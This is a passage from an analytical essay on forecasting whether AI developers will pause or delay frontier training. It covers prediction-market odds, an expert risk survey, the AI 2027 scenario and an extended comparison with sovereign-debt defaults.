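| One of three leading developers pauses all training runs above a certain size, before 2026 | 2.5% on Metaculus and 12% on Manifold, both in 2025 | No developer announced one |
| Three or more frontier developers jointly commit to limit their AI's capabilities, before 2026 | 10% on Metaculus, 2025 | They did not |
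| One of four developers pauses any training or development for safety reasons, before 2027 | 13% on Kalshi, June 2026 | OpenAI paused some training in August |
| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October 2026 | 40% on Polymarket, October 10 | Anthropic announced a six-week delay on November 30 |
| A developer releases a frontier model in 2029 without an outside test for dangerous capabilities | 51% on Metaculus, 2025 | Still open |

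The low forecasts for 2025 were right. The June 2026 forecast of 13 percent looks much too low in hindsight, since OpenAI stopped some of its training less than three months later. Forecasters who relied on the lack of earlier pauses had no reason to expect a sudden change, and the attack on Hugging Face that led to it didn't happen until July.

But the question's wording makes it hard to say how wrong that price was. Kalshi's rule covers a pause in "any" training or development and uses The New York Times to verify the outcome. One trader called the question weird because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns. If everyone had read the rule that way, the price should have been close to 100 percent, so most traders probably expected a stricter reading. Metaculus's stricter rule required a company to pause all runs above a certain size, so OpenAI's partial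 pause might not have counted there.

The Polymarket price shows how much expectations had changed by the fall. Anthropic's announcement came a month after the market's deadline, so a trader who correctly judged that the company was inclined to slow down could still have lost. Timing is often harder to predict than direction, as it was for investors who expected Argentina or Greece to default.

Forecasts of a government race have had less time to prove right or wrong. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviewed his predictions, found growing national-security involvement but no such project, and left this one open. Trump has since created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, but that is much less than a state program to build AGI.

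*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own over three rounds. On average, they gave a 16.6 percent chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took further measures against AI risks. With practical safety measures, the figure was between 5 and 10 percent.

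Those numbers do not measure how likely developers are to break their policies. In the study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and racing could cause such losses even if every developer followed its policy. Saeri and colleagues also describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, which may differ from how often such events happen.

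*AI 2027* tells a story instead of giving a probability, but its two endings imply a view. The racing ending was written first because it seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending was then written as the likeliest way, from the same starting point, for humans to stay in control. In the story, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to pause because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 despite close rivals, so a small lead doesn't make restraint impossible. However, their pauses lasted only weeks, and neither company faced evidence as alarming as OpenBrain's, so the scenario's pessimism about a long pause could still be right.

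The scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. When the AI Futures Project graded it in February 2026, measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In January, the group had published *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. By July, the group was recommending that superintelligence be delayed until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)).

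Other forecasts estimate how much time a safety measure would gain. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and the 14-day wait by about 4 weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

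### Where the comparison with debt fails

The most obvious problem is the shortage of AI cases. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, have adopted safety frameworks of this kind. If each has had one for about two years, there are 24 company-years to learn from, compared with thousands of country-years for debt. Even if no company had deployed a model early in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 percent a year at the 95 percent confidence level. The absence of early deployments so far would therefore not rule out the political forecast.

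This means a forecaster can't take the size of any effect from the debt studies. It is less of a problem for explanations based on private stakes, because a forecaster can examine one executive's shares, job security and board without needing a hundred similar cases. The same applies to beliefs about rivals, which executives sometimes state in public or in court documents. It is more of a problem for the claim that developers gamble when they fall behind, because that claim describes a pattern, and the evidence for it outside AI is already mixed.

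AI can also cause irreversible harm that reaches the person responsible. A president whose country defaults on its debt may lose office but does not expect to die, and lenders usually return within a few years. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall published weights, and nobody could reverse an AI takeover.

Fear for their own lives should make leaders less willing to gamble for recovery, even when they are sure to lose office. But this fear restrains only those who think their own decision adds noticeably to the danger, and most failures of an AI model would leave its developer's chief executive unharmed. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for preventing them. The study calls this a form of moral hazard, meaning that people take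 more risk when others bear the harm. For harms short of a global catastrophe, leaders' private stakes should therefore affect their decisions much as they do with debt.

Beliefs about rivals remain an especially strong explanation for risk-taking when the danger is shared. An executive who expects a rival's model to cause the same catastrophe gains little safety by holding back, as in Tan's race. The effect of reputation depends more on the scale of the harm. Concern for its reputation can restrain a developer that expects to make and keep many more promises, but a damaged reputation is no penalty after a disaster that leaves no future dealings.

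Companies are also easier to constrain than states. Governments can stop a developer, courts can make it pay damages, and its owners can sell it, whereas creditors can do little to a country. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to blockers than in a forecast about debt, and check which of them would know about a missing safeguard. Domestic conflict can affect a government's decisions about AI just as it affects decisions about debt. For a company, the closest equivalent is conflict with staff, customers and investors, who can leave more easily than citizens can, so their threats may work faster.

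A developer that depends on new funding can face something like a lenders' panic. If each investor expects the others to stop investing, the company may be unable to afford a delay that it otherwise could have. Anthropic's share price rose on the day of its delay, which suggests that this was not a serious danger for it in November, but a weaker company might have less patient investors.

Rapid change limits how long any of these forecasts stay useful. In a war of attrition, each side learns only slowly how much loss the other can bear. Developers may change rank several times in a year, and new models can change both the danger and the prize before anyone gives in. An executive's shareholdings and a board's legal powers usually change more slowly, so evidence about private stakes should stay useful longer than evidence about who is ahead.

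A forecaster should revise the inputs after a major release, a serious incident, a change of chief executive or a new version of the policy. The forecast should also fall as time passes without an early deployment. If the risk in the worked example is spread evenly over the year and the first six months pass without one, the chance for the remaining six months is about 6 percent. Leaving the forecast at 12 percent would assume that the monthly risk had roughly doubled.
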